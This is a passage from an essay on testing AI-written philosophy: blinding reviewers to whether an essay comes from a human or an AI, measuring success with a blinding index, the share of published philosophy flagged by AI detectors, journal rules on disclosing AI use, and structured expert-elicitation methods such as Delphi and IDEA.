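The organisers could start by asking both a philosopher and the AI to argue, in at most 3,000 words, that promises to the dead are binding. A reviewer who dislikes that conclusion will probably judge both essays harshly. A single pair would only compare one philosopher's essay with one AI essay, so the organisers should use several authors and about twenty questions.

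Without the limit on length, reviewers might favour the AI's essays for being longer, and the organisers might wrongly credit the AI with better reasoning. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) used a language model to rate peer reviews by humans and AI systems, and found that length and venue explained 74% of the raw gap between the two groups' scores.

Next, an editor puts all the essays into a common format and removes the marks of AI style. *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) mentions words such as "load-bearing", sentences built on "it's not X, but Y", and bold type in odd places. An editor can remove these without changing the argument, but removing other marks would change the content. Strohmaier recently reviewed a computer science paper that he considered clearly AI-written. Its sentences were long chains of semicolons and dashes, but it also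 dwelt on negligible details and left important information to the appendices. Breaking up the sentences would only disguise the paper's source, while moving the important information to the front would improve the paper. The editor should therefore be free to change wording and punctuation, but not the premises, the examples or their order.

Software might do some of the editing, but somebody would have to check the results. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) presents a method for making models' prose less AI-like. To check quality, one of its authors scored 60 pairs of texts for fluency and relevance without knowing which version of a model had produced each text. A rewrite that changed "lasts" to "usually lasts" in the second premise about promises would still be fluent and relevant, but the argument would no longer be valid.

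Before using the edited essays, the organisers can also test whether the editing has hidden the AI's style. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), two raters independently compared 40 abstracts with rewrites by two models and noted recurring patterns of vocabulary, structure or tone. If outsiders did the same with the edited essays and could still list the AI's patterns, the essays would need more editing.

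The organisers should then randomly assign each reviewer one essay from each pair. Otherwise they might send the AI's essays to people they expect to like them. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) used a similar design for scientific theories. Two professors rated anonymised samples of 160 and 80 theories in random order, without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced each one.

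After a reviewer has submitted her verdict, the organisers ask who she thinks wrote the essay, and why. Asking earlier would draw her attention to the source. Even at the end, the question can prompt a suspicion she didn't have while reading. In the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, hardly anyone suspected a machine until the researchers mentioned one, and then most participants could usually pick out its passages. The organisers should first ask whether she formed a view about the author while reading, and then ask her to guess.

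Editors can't rely on a referee's report to reveal her suspicion that AI wrote a paper. In Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), one philosopher talks of recommending that papers be rejected "in a way that doesn't have to cite their having been AI-written". The same philosopher is uncomfortable with rejecting an otherwise publishable paper because AI wrote it, so these papers presumably had other faults. But an editor reading such a report couldn't tell how much the suspicion had influenced the recommendation.

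### A blinding index

Researchers who run drug trials face the same problem, because patients may work out whether they received the drug or a placebo. In 2004, the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed a measure that also suits a review panel. The organisers calculate it once for the readers of the AI essays and once for the readers of the human ones:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / number of readers

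A reader who answers "don't know" is included in the total number of readers but not counted as a correct or wrong guess. An index of 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, and 0 means that there were as many correct guesses as wrong ones, as there would be on average if everyone tossed a coin.

The AI and human essays need separate indices. Suppose half of the essays are by humans, and every reviewer assumes that a human wrote whatever she is reading. Half of the guesses will be correct, as if the reviewers had guessed at random. Separate indices would be −1 for the AI essays and 1 for the human ones, which would show that the reviewers all made the same assumption.

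Now suppose that 200 reviewers read one essay each, with these invented results:

| True author | Guessed AI | Endorsed, among these | Guessed human | Endorsed, among these | All endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 18 | 40 | 24 | 42 |
| Human | 40 | 12 | 60 | 36 | 48 |

The index is (60 − 40)/100, or 0.2, in both groups, so the reviewers did somewhat better than chance. The human essays received 48 endorsements and the AI essays 42, but this difference disappears among reviewers who made the same guess. Those who guessed AI endorsed 30% of the essays and those who guessed human endorsed 60%, whoever had written them. The human essays' lead may therefore come entirely from suspicion of the AI essays. With 200 reviewers, a gap of six points could easily be luck, but a gap of 30 points between the two guesses would be easy to detect.

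However, a reviewer's guess about whether an AI wrote an essay can result from her verdict as well as influence it. If she finds a blunder, she may infer that an AI made it, just as a patient who recovers may infer that he got the drug. Her stated reasons for the guess help a little in telling which came first. A better check is to prepare two versions of the same AI essay, one with the stylistic marks of AI writing and one without, and randomly assign each reviewer one of them. The argument is identical in both, so it can't explain a difference in endorsements, though clumsier prose in one version still might.

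### How well readers can tell

The best-known test with philosophers is now dated. In 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser reported on a version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, that they had trained further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett and the model, then asked readers to pick his answer from a set that also included four of the model's. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants were close to chance. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of AI in research, likewise describes experts as better than chance at this but less reliable than expected.

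The result doesn't apply directly to a panel. The experts knew Dennett's views and style, whereas a panel won't usually know the philosopher whose essay it reads. But a long essay gives a reader more evidence of its source than a short answer does, and philosophers have since seen a lot of AI prose.

*A moral Turing test* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged whether a human or a language model had written the justification for a choice. They did consistently better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. If readers were right 75% of the time about both kinds of text and nobody answered "don't know", the blinding index would be 0.5.

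Matthew Braham, a commenter on Daily Nous who teaches ethics, gave colleagues an AI-detection test using short hotel reviews and reported scores of 53% to 66%. Another commenter scored 75% while only half paying attention, and objected that hotel reviews are formulaic. Braham agreed that longer and more complex texts are easier to identify, but expected that to change as AI improves.

### How much human philosophy is human

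Software appears to detect AI text better than most readers do, at least in long English texts. *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl 2026) applied an open-source detector called MELD to papers of at least 1,500 words from the journals *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo* and from two large archives. MELD scores text for signs of AI. Noichl used papers from 2021 and 2022, before AI text was common, to set a score threshold with a false positive rate of 1%. MELD's developers found that, at that rate, it caught 99.7% of the AI texts in their own test set. In a sample of nearly 12,000 published papers, about 12% of the text from 2026 scored above the threshold.

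That 12% is a share of text. It includes passages that a model only polished or translated, so it doesn't reveal how many arguments came from an AI. The error rates themselves change the estimate only slightly. Allowing for both gives

(0.12 − 0.01) / (0.997 − 0.01) ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. But the 99.7% may be too high for the newest models, on which Noichl suspects that MELD is weaker than Pangram, a commercial detector. If MELD caught only 80% of AI text in these papers, the same calculation would give 14%.

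Studies that count papers containing any AI text report higher figures. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that Pangram flagged at least one 300-word passage in almost half of recent economics papers on a large preprint server, but in almost none from 2022. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg 2026) cites a study that found AI writing in 29% of the science and engineering dissertations filed in the United States in 2026, and in none filed before 2023.

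This is a problem for organisers who take their human essays from recent journals. If AI text makes up 12% of published philosophy, at least about 12% of papers contain some, and a random set of 20 has at least a 92% chance of including at least one of them. A reviewer who correctly detects AI in a supposedly human essay will count as wrong, which makes the blinding look more successful than it was. Any real difference in quality between human and AI essays will also look smaller.

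Papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would avoid most of this, but reviewers might recognise them and the AI might have been trained on them. Commissioned essays would be better, although the organisers would have to trust the philosophers not to use AI and the reviewers not to paste the essays into an AI detector.

### Blinding in existing tests of AI philosophy

In the three-year study by Meng and colleagues, participants rated anonymised answers, but guessing which ones were the AI's was not part of the procedure. They had written the questions to expose differences between humans and AI, so they may well have been looking for clues. The high marks they gave the AI for originality are more striking if they recognised its answers, given their scepticism in interviews. If they thought professors had written those answers, a preference for human work may have raised the marks.

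The judges of the *AI Philosophy Competition*, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, know that every entry is mainly AI-generated. They can still pick the best of the entries, but knowing the source could raise or lower their opinion of the whole set.

Weinberg (2026) reports in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* that the Marc Sanders Foundation will offer two $20,000 prizes in the philosophy of mind, one for essays written without AI and one that allows but doesn't require AI assistance. Entrants for the second prize must remove anything that would disclose whether a model helped them, or which one. The judges won't know how much help a given essay had, but presumably they will know which prize they are judging. To compare the two sets blind, the same judges would have to read all the essays mixed together.

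Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher, designed a smaller test for the Manifold Markets forecasting question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* Three judges who have studied philosophy each read four summaries of under a page. Three of the summaries present ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that are new to the judge, and the fourth presents an original idea that an AI generated and Pfau selected. Each judge ranks the four ideas by how impressed she would be if a peer had thought of them. The AI succeeds if at least two judges do not rank its idea last. Pfau said he would try to hide the source, but that the result would stand even if the judges recognised it.

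The standard is low. If the AI's ideas were exactly as impressive as the encyclopedia's, it would succeed 84% of the time. If each judge had a 60% chance of putting its idea last, it would still succeed 35% of the time. A judge may also be impressed by an idea she thinks is false. Pfau planned to recruit the judges in late 2025. Traders on the site at one point put the chance of success at 15%. There seems to be no public record of the outcome.

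### What a human author is evidence of

Eric Schwitzgebel, who worked on both the Dennett experiment and the studies of order effects, thinks readers benefit from knowing whether a human wrote a text. In a July 2026 essay, excerpted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he argued that journals should reject AI-written submissions. An article offers evidence for a view, but readers have limited time and expertise, so they also need evidence of how good that evidence is, and expert authorship provides some. Schwitzgebel thinks experts' word choices reflect a sensitivity to their subject that they may not notice themselves. A philosopher who only approves an AI's draft contributes less of this sensitivity, because it is easy to accept a word one would never have chosen. Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, and he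 doesn't object to every use of AI in writing.

If he is right, the editing that blinding requires does some damage, because an editor who gives every essay the same style may remove the word choices that made the philosopher's essay better. Asking the philosopher to approve the edited version won't help much if authors approve edits without checking them carefully. The organisers could leave half of the pairs unedited, accept a higher blinding index for those, and see whether the human essays do better in the unedited pairs.

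Dale Miller replied to Schwitzgebel that human authorship is useful evidence about an unpublished paper found online, but that publication in a journal such as *Ethics* is strong enough evidence to make human authorship much less important. A commenter calling himself Grumpy Logician objected that published papers vary greatly in quality, even in top journals, and that an author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the referees. Miller agreed that he would rather read someone he respects, but he saw no clear reason to prefer an unknown human to an AI.

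How far journal acceptance reduces the difference between human and AI papers depends on how well the journal tells sound papers from unsound ones. Suppose that 40% of human submissions and 20% of AI submissions are sound. If a journal is 50 times as likely to accept a sound paper as an unsound one, 97% of the human papers it accepts and 93% of the AI papers will be sound, so the author hardly matters. If it is only three times as likely, roughly the ratio that the 2014 NeurIPS decisions suggest, the figures are 67% and 43%. Miller's reply therefore works only if journals are far more discriminating than the NeurIPS committees may have been.

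Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about experts' choice of words, but objects that nobody can verify that a human wrote a paper. A rule requiring human authorship would depend on authors' promises and editors' sense of what sounds human, and peer review would lose even the appearance of anonymity.

Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading if an AI had found it. The proof by Alpöge and Claude was clearly worth having, but mathematicians didn't need evidence about its author because Lean had checked it, whereas readers of a philosophical essay may need such evidence.

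Organisers can blind the reviewers and still use the evidence that Schwitzgebel values, because they know who wrote each essay. They can include that knowledge in the starting figure, as an editor can with an author's record. With the same starting figures as before, an endorsement from the imagined reviewer, whose ratio is 2, would raise the chance that a human's argument is sound from 40% to 57%, and an AI's from 20% to 33%.

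The organisers can't fix every problem that blinding creates, though. Another commenter noticed that he used to persevere with difficult passages because a human had written them and he assumed they would make sense, but he didn't have that confidence in difficult passages by Claude. A blinded reviewer doesn't know which attitude to take, so she may spend an afternoon on a meaningless paragraph or give up on one that contains the best point in the essay.

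### Readers whom blinding doesn't change

If the organisers had hidden the source, Carla could not have relied on her trust in the system and might have checked the premises. David would have given the same answer, because he was following his colleagues.

Blinding wouldn't have changed Bernard's answer either, since he was moved by the bedside scene and never considered who wrote it. When half of a panel checks the argument and the other half defers to the system, an endorsement has a ratio of about 1.26. Blinding would restore it to 2 if those who deferred then checked as well as the others. If the other half are instead like Bernard and endorse any well-written essay, the ratio for well-written essays is also about 1.26, and blinding doesn't change it. The editing could even make the panel worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, if it made clumsy essays with unsound arguments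 as pleasant to read as the rest.

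## Journal rules on disclosing AI authorship

A journal that wants source-blinded review must keep its referees from learning that an AI wrote a paper, but most journals now ask authors to disclose such help. If an author discloses it in the manuscript, the referees will know about it, which can raise or lower their ratings by an unknown amount. The essay on promises would therefore get a blinded review only if its author hid Claude's part in it.

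Journals ask for disclosure because somebody has to answer for what they publish. Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026) describes the kind of case editors fear, involving an article about the Enhanced Games, a sporting event that permits doping. The Prindle Post (2026) discusses an earlier paper in *Bioethics*, in which Ognjen Arandjelović had scrutinised the process that led to its publication. An author who expects to answer for mistakes has a reason to check every reference and reread her premises before submitting, though others can't detect a doubtful premise as easily as a fake reference.

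### When the editor, the referees and the readers find out

Editors, readers and referees need this information at different times, so the conflict is less severe than it looks. An editor needs it at submission, because she has to know who will take responsibility for the paper and may want an assistant to check the references before sending it to a referee. Readers need it at publication, since many will rely on the article without checking it and, as Schwitzgebel argued at Daily Nous, a human expert's authorship is some evidence of quality. Referees can do most of their work without it. A referee testing whether claims outlast their holders can look for a counterexample whoever wrote the essay, and the journal can tell her about Claude's role after she submits her recommendation.

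Some existing rules would need only a small change to let referees assess a paper before learning how the authors used AI. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), authors describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the submitted work. Referees normally see only the submitted work. If authors left the description out of the work until the referees had reported, the editor would still learn of the AI use from the cover letter.

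If the referee learns the source only after she has reported, the journal can ask whether she wants to add anything and keep both answers. If she found no flaw before but now recommends rejection, the editor can ask what changed. "I have since looked up the third reference and it doesn't exist" is a reason, and the editor can discount a new recommendation that comes without one. The delay also gives authors less to lose by being honest. If an AI label would cut a paper's chance of acceptance from 10% to 8%, an author who discloses to the referees loses a fifth of her chances, while one who discloses only to the editor loses nothing unless the editor is biased too. Since editors seem to favour some authors even after reading the reviews, a journal could have an assistant hold the disclosure statement until the editor has reached a provisional decision.

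A referee might object that she never agreed to spend time reviewing a paper written by an AI. The journal could address this by asking all the referees it invites, for every paper, whether they are willing to review work that an AI may have written. Those who agree will not be a random sample of philosophers, but they won't be able to tell from the question whether an AI wrote a particular paper.

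Referees who begin to suspect AI authorship partway through a review are harder to deal with. Daily Nous advises them not to paste the manuscript into a detector, which may breach confidentiality and give a wrong answer, but to send the editor a few passages that seem AI-written, with an explanation. Writing to the editor keeps the suspicion out of the report, where it could be mistaken for a judgement of the argument. But if the editor confirms or denies the suspicion, the referee is no longer blind to whether AI was used. The editor would do better to thank the referee, say that the journal has the author's statement on file, and ask for a verdict on the text.

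### The article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

As far as published accounts show, the best-documented case so far did not use any such procedure. In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Its listed author is Simon Goldstein, an associate professor at the University of Hong Kong. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest.

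The byline names only Goldstein. The article mentions Claude in its acknowledgements, which the journal prints at the end. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, a Swedish opinion piece, adds that Goldstein included a report on how he and Claude had worked. She also cites an email from the editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, explaining why Claude isn't a co-author: the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow journals to list AI systems as authors. (Svensson calls the article entirely Claude's work, which leaves out a good deal of Goldstein's.)

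Goldstein was unusually open by these standards. Still, a reader who starts at the top sees a philosopher's name and learns about Claude only after finishing. A human byline might make readers more lenient, as a human label did with the fallacious comments, so this differs from reading without a label. A journal that wanted readers to approach the argument without either label would have to leave both the byline and the statement about AI off the first page, which few authors would accept. If the byline stays, the statement about AI belongs next to it. Brennan, quoted in *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre 2026), called it "a reasonable question" whether journals should require more prominent disclosure in such cases, and said that comments on Goldstein's post might inform the journal's policy.

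Philosophers had left more than 340 comments by late September. According to Svensson, some agreed with Goldstein that philosophy aims at new, important truths and that AI can help find them, while others wanted to resign and write with pen and paper in the woods. Many complained that the article was wordy and clumsy.

Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that the journal changed its rules sooner, before the end of August. The new policy, which associate editor Seth Lazar posted online, is based on the idea that journals both spread new knowledge and identify and credential talented researchers. Researchers have many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to show their talent, so the journal decided to protect publication as a credential.

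The reasoning resembles the argument about endorsements, applied to people. In an invented example, 30% of talented researchers and 5% of the rest could publish in a good journal unaided, so a talented researcher would be six times as likely to publish. If AI raised these figures to 60% and 40%, a talented researcher would be only 1.5 times as likely to publish, and a hiring committee would learn much less from a publication, even if every article had improved. Kaufman would deny that philosophy journals spread knowledge at all, but on his view they have even more reason to care who wrote an article.

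### What the acceptance showed about the argument

The organisers would be wrong to count this acceptance as an endorsement of an AI's position, because Goldstein supplied the thesis. He also corrected errors and developed some of the arguments, so the journal accepted a paper that a professional philosopher had already checked and helped develop. Its decision is at most evidence about what Goldstein and Claude can do together.

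The journal's reason for accepting the article also matters. Linacre says the journal published it knowingly to provoke debate about scholarship, and both Goldstein and Brennan have called it an experiment. Provoking debate can be a good reason to publish, but it would apply just as well to an unsound argument. Suppose, using invented figures, that a journal ordinarily accepts 9% of sound papers and 3% of unsound ones. Sound papers are then three times as likely to be accepted, so acceptance raises the chance that an argument is sound from 20% to 43%. Now suppose that, for papers written openly by AI, the journal also accepts a quarter of those it would otherwise reject, because they will start a useful discussion. It then accepts about 32% of the sound papers and 27% of the unsound ones. Sound papers are now only about 1.2 times as likely to be accepted, and acceptance raises the chance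 that the argument is sound from 20% to only 23%. The real editors may have applied their normal standard in full, but nobody outside the journal can tell from the acceptance alone.

The referees' reports would be better evidence than the journal's decision if we knew what the referees had been thinking about. Svensson and Linacre establish that the journal knew of Claude's part, but neither describes what the journal told the referees. If the referees didn't know, they probably assumed that a philosopher had written the paper, and may have been more lenient as a result. If they did know, they may have been harsher, or more curious. An organiser who wanted to use their verdicts would need the reports, including the referees' reasons for accepting each premise.

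To interpret even a blind acceptance, readers would need to know how many AI papers were submitted. Weinberg reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. If journals received 500 unsound AI papers and accepted 3% of them, 15 would appear in print, and each would look like a success for AI philosophy to anyone who didn't know about the 485 rejections.

The later ban is not evidence against the argument, because the journal's stated reason is about credentials and would apply equally to a flawless paper. But if users follow the rules, the journal's future publications won't show whether AI systems can write good political philosophy, because the ban excludes their work regardless of quality.

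### Who counts as the author

Wiley's rule uses "author" to mean whoever is responsible for a text, while the journal's new policy uses it to mean whoever wrote the words. Claude wrote most of the words in Goldstein's article, but Goldstein is responsible for all of them. The article therefore had no AI author under Wiley's rule, yet it is the kind of AI-authored content that the journal has now prohibited.

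Most policies use "author" in the sense that involves responsibility. Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* presents the argument of Douglas Portmore, who edits *Ethics*, that an AI tool can't be an author or co-author because it can't take moral and legal responsibility for a submission. The journal adopted this view in its AI policy, which Daily Nous reprints in *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025). The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose advice many journals follow, took the same position in 2023. It asks authors to state in the paper, where referees will see it, which tool they used and how.

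The *Ethics* policy, as Daily Nous quotes it, counts it as plagiarism for an author to present an AI's sentences as her own, or to ask an AI for objections to her argument and pass them off as hers. In the comments there, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran said he had first read this as a ban on pasting in any sentence from a model. After Portmore's clarifications, he concluded that it doesn't cover an author who writes a rough paragraph of 12 sentences and has a model tighten it to four, but he was still unsure what he had to disclose.

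*What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg 2026) describes a simpler test proposed by Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at Southampton. Other things equal, an author may ask an AI to do whatever she may ask a person to do. She may have it transcribe interviews or suggest cuts, but she may not have it write the article without disclosing that. The test gives an odd result for Goldstein's article. If a PhD student had done what Claude did, many people would expect the student's name in the byline, but publishers don't allow an AI's name there. Naming the AI in the acknowledgements is a compromise between giving credit and assigning responsibility.

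Publishers differ more on how much to disclose. De Gruyter Brill's *AI-Policy for Authors* requires disclosure when an AI's output contributed significantly to any part of a manuscript, but exempts simple proofreading and copy-editing. John Benjamins' *AI Policy*, updated in July 2026, covers any AI tool used in the research or the preparation of the paper, and supplies a model sentence with blanks for the tool and the reason. Open Library of Humanities' *OLH Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* does not require journals to print an AI statement with every article. Two authors who used Claude in the same way might therefore have to tell all their readers at one press but very few people at another, so the absence of a statement means different things in different journals.

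Bans on AI-generated content have been rare, at least outside philosophy. Purdy, in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, found that all but one of the policies he studied allowed it. The exception was the *Science* family of journals, which dropped its ban in favour of disclosure in November 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has instead moved towards a ban.

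The preprint server arXiv holds authors responsible for AI-generated text without relying on disclosure. TechSpot (2026) reports that under arXiv's code of conduct, everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of its contents, however they were generated. arXiv suspends authors for a year for leaving in clear signs of unchecked AI text. CERN Courier quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as requiring "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations of papers that don't exist or a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. This works for mistakes that anyone can confirm, but an essay that overlooks the Sunday visits contains no such evidence.

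### How many authors disclose

Few authors seem to follow the disclosure rules. In a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. The use of AI writing tools still grew sharply, with no significant difference between journals with and without a policy. He and Bu also searched the full text of 164,000 papers. Of the roughly 75,000 published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) explicitly disclosed AI use.

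Many of the 99.9% of authors who disclosed nothing broke no rule, because they didn't use AI, used it only in ways that their journal exempts, or submitted before their journal had a policy. But even if only one author in ten had used AI in a way that called for a statement, there should have been 7,500 statements, and 76 is about 1% of that. The study covers many fields, so the disclosure rate in philosophy may be higher or lower.

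So few papers disclose AI use that comparing them with the rest would reveal little about philosophy produced with AI. The rest include many papers written with AI, and the authors who do disclose are unusual. Some are scrupulous, and others, like Goldstein, have made the use of AI part of the point of their work. If their papers did well with referees, the reason might be the kind of person who discloses rather than their use of AI.

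Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, argues that incentives discourage disclosure. Journals require authors to disclose AI help, but the profession thinks less of those who do, and more so the more help they had. Authors therefore have the strongest reason to hide AI help when readers most need to know about it. Withholding the disclosure statement from referees would reduce the penalty during review, but the author's colleagues would still read it on publication.

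### Sponsors, full records and no policing

Loi proposes a publication venue outside the usual competition for prestige, where authors would have to disclose everything and document how they worked with the AI. These records might be more useful than the articles for validating an AI's position. They would show whether the AI or the human came up with the premise that claims outlast their holders, and whether the published essay was the first draft or the best of fifty. Referees who read the records would know the source, so the venue would have to withhold the records until the referees had given their verdicts. A venue without prestige may also have trouble attracting good authors and careful referees.

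A different proposal, the sponsorship model, would let ordinary journals accept AI-written work if a human author sponsors it. Its defenders say this would prevent endless submission queues, help editors evaluate papers efficiently and add accountability. They would also allow journals that publish only human work, much as some journals publish only work by undergraduates. Goldstein was in effect a sponsor, though he did more than the name suggests.

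Sponsors could improve what reaches the referees. If the imagined reviewer sponsored only the arguments she endorsed, a third of her submissions would be sound, compared with a fifth of everything the system wrote. That third would already reflect her endorsement, so organisers shouldn't count her again among the philosophers who accept the argument. Sponsorship also depends on sponsors reading what they submit. Someone who sponsors every argument she can get to further her career provides no evidence about whether any of them is sound, and adds to the flood of submissions. A limit on how many papers each person may sponsor in a year would make her choose among them.

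Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, argues that editors should stop trying to find out who or what wrote a paper. He has edited *Bioethics* for 25 years and attributes the steep rise in submissions to AI drafting. The figures from He and Bu support him at least to the extent that editors who rely on disclosure mainly police people who admit to using AI. If editors stop asking about authorship, there is also no disclosure statement in the manuscript to bias referees.

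Schuklenk's proposal suits a journal whose only aim is to publish good articles. It is less suitable for one that also wants to credential researchers, and it would do little for organisers who want to know how well AI systems do philosophy, because they could no longer match a journal's verdict on a paper to the paper's source. He could reply that few authors tell the truth about the source now. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions from journals' records, and another reason for organisers to commission their own essays.

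### The editors' conference

Journals may soon try to agree on some of this. The Marc Sanders Foundation is funding the conference that Weinberg announced, which will take place at New York University on April 3 and 4, 2027. Barry Lam, the foundation's associate director, lists confirmed participants from the American Philosophical Association and about a dozen journals and publishers, including university presses and the journals *Mind*, *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Legal scholars will cover copyright. Lam plans panel discussions and few talks.

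Easwaran doubts that such a large and varied profession can or should coordinate. He would prefer that smaller communities work out different responses without undercutting one another too much. Another commenter expected philosophers to agree about free will sooner than about this. The disagreement over whether journals are for credentialing or for spreading knowledge looks hard to settle in two days, since a journal that prohibits AI-written articles and one that accepts them from sponsors may have different purposes.

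Editors who disagree about bans could still agree on a common form for recording what an author disclosed, when each referee learned of it, and what the referee recommended before and after. Lam has invited philosophers with original data on these questions to apply, and so far nobody seems to have collected data of this kind.

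## Expert panels that keep judgements independent

David was following his colleagues, so hiding the source of the essay on promises would not have changed his answer. The same problem arises when risk analysts ask engineers how likely a dam is to fail and the engineers have been talking to one another. Risk analysts address it with structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements, usually with private ratings before any discussion. Four such procedures are widely used, and they differ in how much of the experts' independence they preserve.

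### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and the classical model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, which they answer privately. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers, often with some of the reasons, and invites everyone to revise. After two or more rounds, the average or median of the final answers becomes the result. In one early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest in the first round and about twice the lowest in the last. Nobody knows whether the final answers were any better. Only the first answers are independent. Anonymity stops experts from deferring to the most senior person, but they can still join the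 majority.

In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), the experts also talk to each other. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes the steps. Each expert first gives a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound. The facilitator combines these, the group discusses the results, and each expert can then update her estimate. The final answer combines the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree. Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, recommend a version for journals in which reviewers write down their reasoning before they share it.

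The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also begins with private judgements and a discussion, but it ends with one answer from the whole group. The facilitator asks the experts to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. This suits an engineer who needs a single set of probabilities for a model, but it works badly for counting endorsements. Ten reviewers would produce one verdict, and the organisers would have to go back to the private judgements to find out whether it reflected ten separate checks or one forceful speaker's opinion.

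Roger Cooke's classical model can combine experts' judgements without any discussion between them. Besides the real questions, experts answer seed questions, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that she is 90% sure contains the truth. If she answers 20 seed questions, about 18 of the true answers should fall inside her ranges. If only 11 do, she is overconfident, and her answers to the real questions get less weight, perhaps none. Among experts who pass this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight. The experts can remain independent throughout, but one or two good performers can get most of the weight, which may in effect shrink the panel.

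All four methods have done fairly well on questions that have answers, though some have been tested much more than others. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi and found that it beat an average of separate individual judgements in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues used IDEA with five groups of five people to predict whether 25 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. The predictions were right 84% of the time. IDEA also did well against prediction markets in early studies, according to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*. For the classical model, Abigail Colson and Cooke weighted experts by their answers to some of the seed questions and tested the weighted answers on the rest. The weighted answers scored better than an equal-weight average in 26 of 33 studies. They did so because their ranges were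 narrower, since they were slightly worse calibrated. SHELF has been tested less, but it beat both the classical model and equal weighting in a 2021 comparison built around a clinical trial.

### What happens when experts see one another's answers

Delphi and IDEA both show experts what the others think. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of this alone in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, put each student in a separate cubicle, and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered every question five times and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the remaining two.

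When students could see other answers, their estimates converged, but the group's combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also tended to lie nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer needed more of the central estimates to enclose it than in groups without feedback. Yet the students who had seen other answers became more confident. They had no reason to conform, because they were paid only for accuracy and no professor was present.

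It would be a mistake to conclude that these students would have done better alone. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance

If four people estimate 60, 80, 130 and 150 when the truth is 100, their average is 105. Its squared error is 25, which equals the average individual squared error of 1,350 minus the variance of 1,325. If all four then adopt the average, each person's squared error falls to 25 and the variance falls to zero, but the squared error of the average stays at 25. Each person is much better informed, but the change adds nothing for someone who already had the four separate estimates, and it will make the question look settled to anyone who sees only the final answers. Simon Farrell pointed out the benefit to individuals in a reply to Lorenz and colleagues, who had noted a slight fall in the group's error.

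In later experiments, some groups did improve. Becker and Brackbill reported in 2017 that sharing estimates reliably made the average more accurate when everyone had equal influence. The more accurate people revised their answers less, so the others moved towards them. Open discussion is less predictable, because one talkative or persuasive person can lead the group. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, argue that discussion led this way helps only if the leader's estimate is on the same side of the average as the truth. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that concentrated influence helped on some tasks and hurt on others, depending on how the first estimates were spread. *Individuals, Crowds,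 and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) reports that individuals improve even under conditions that make their group worse.

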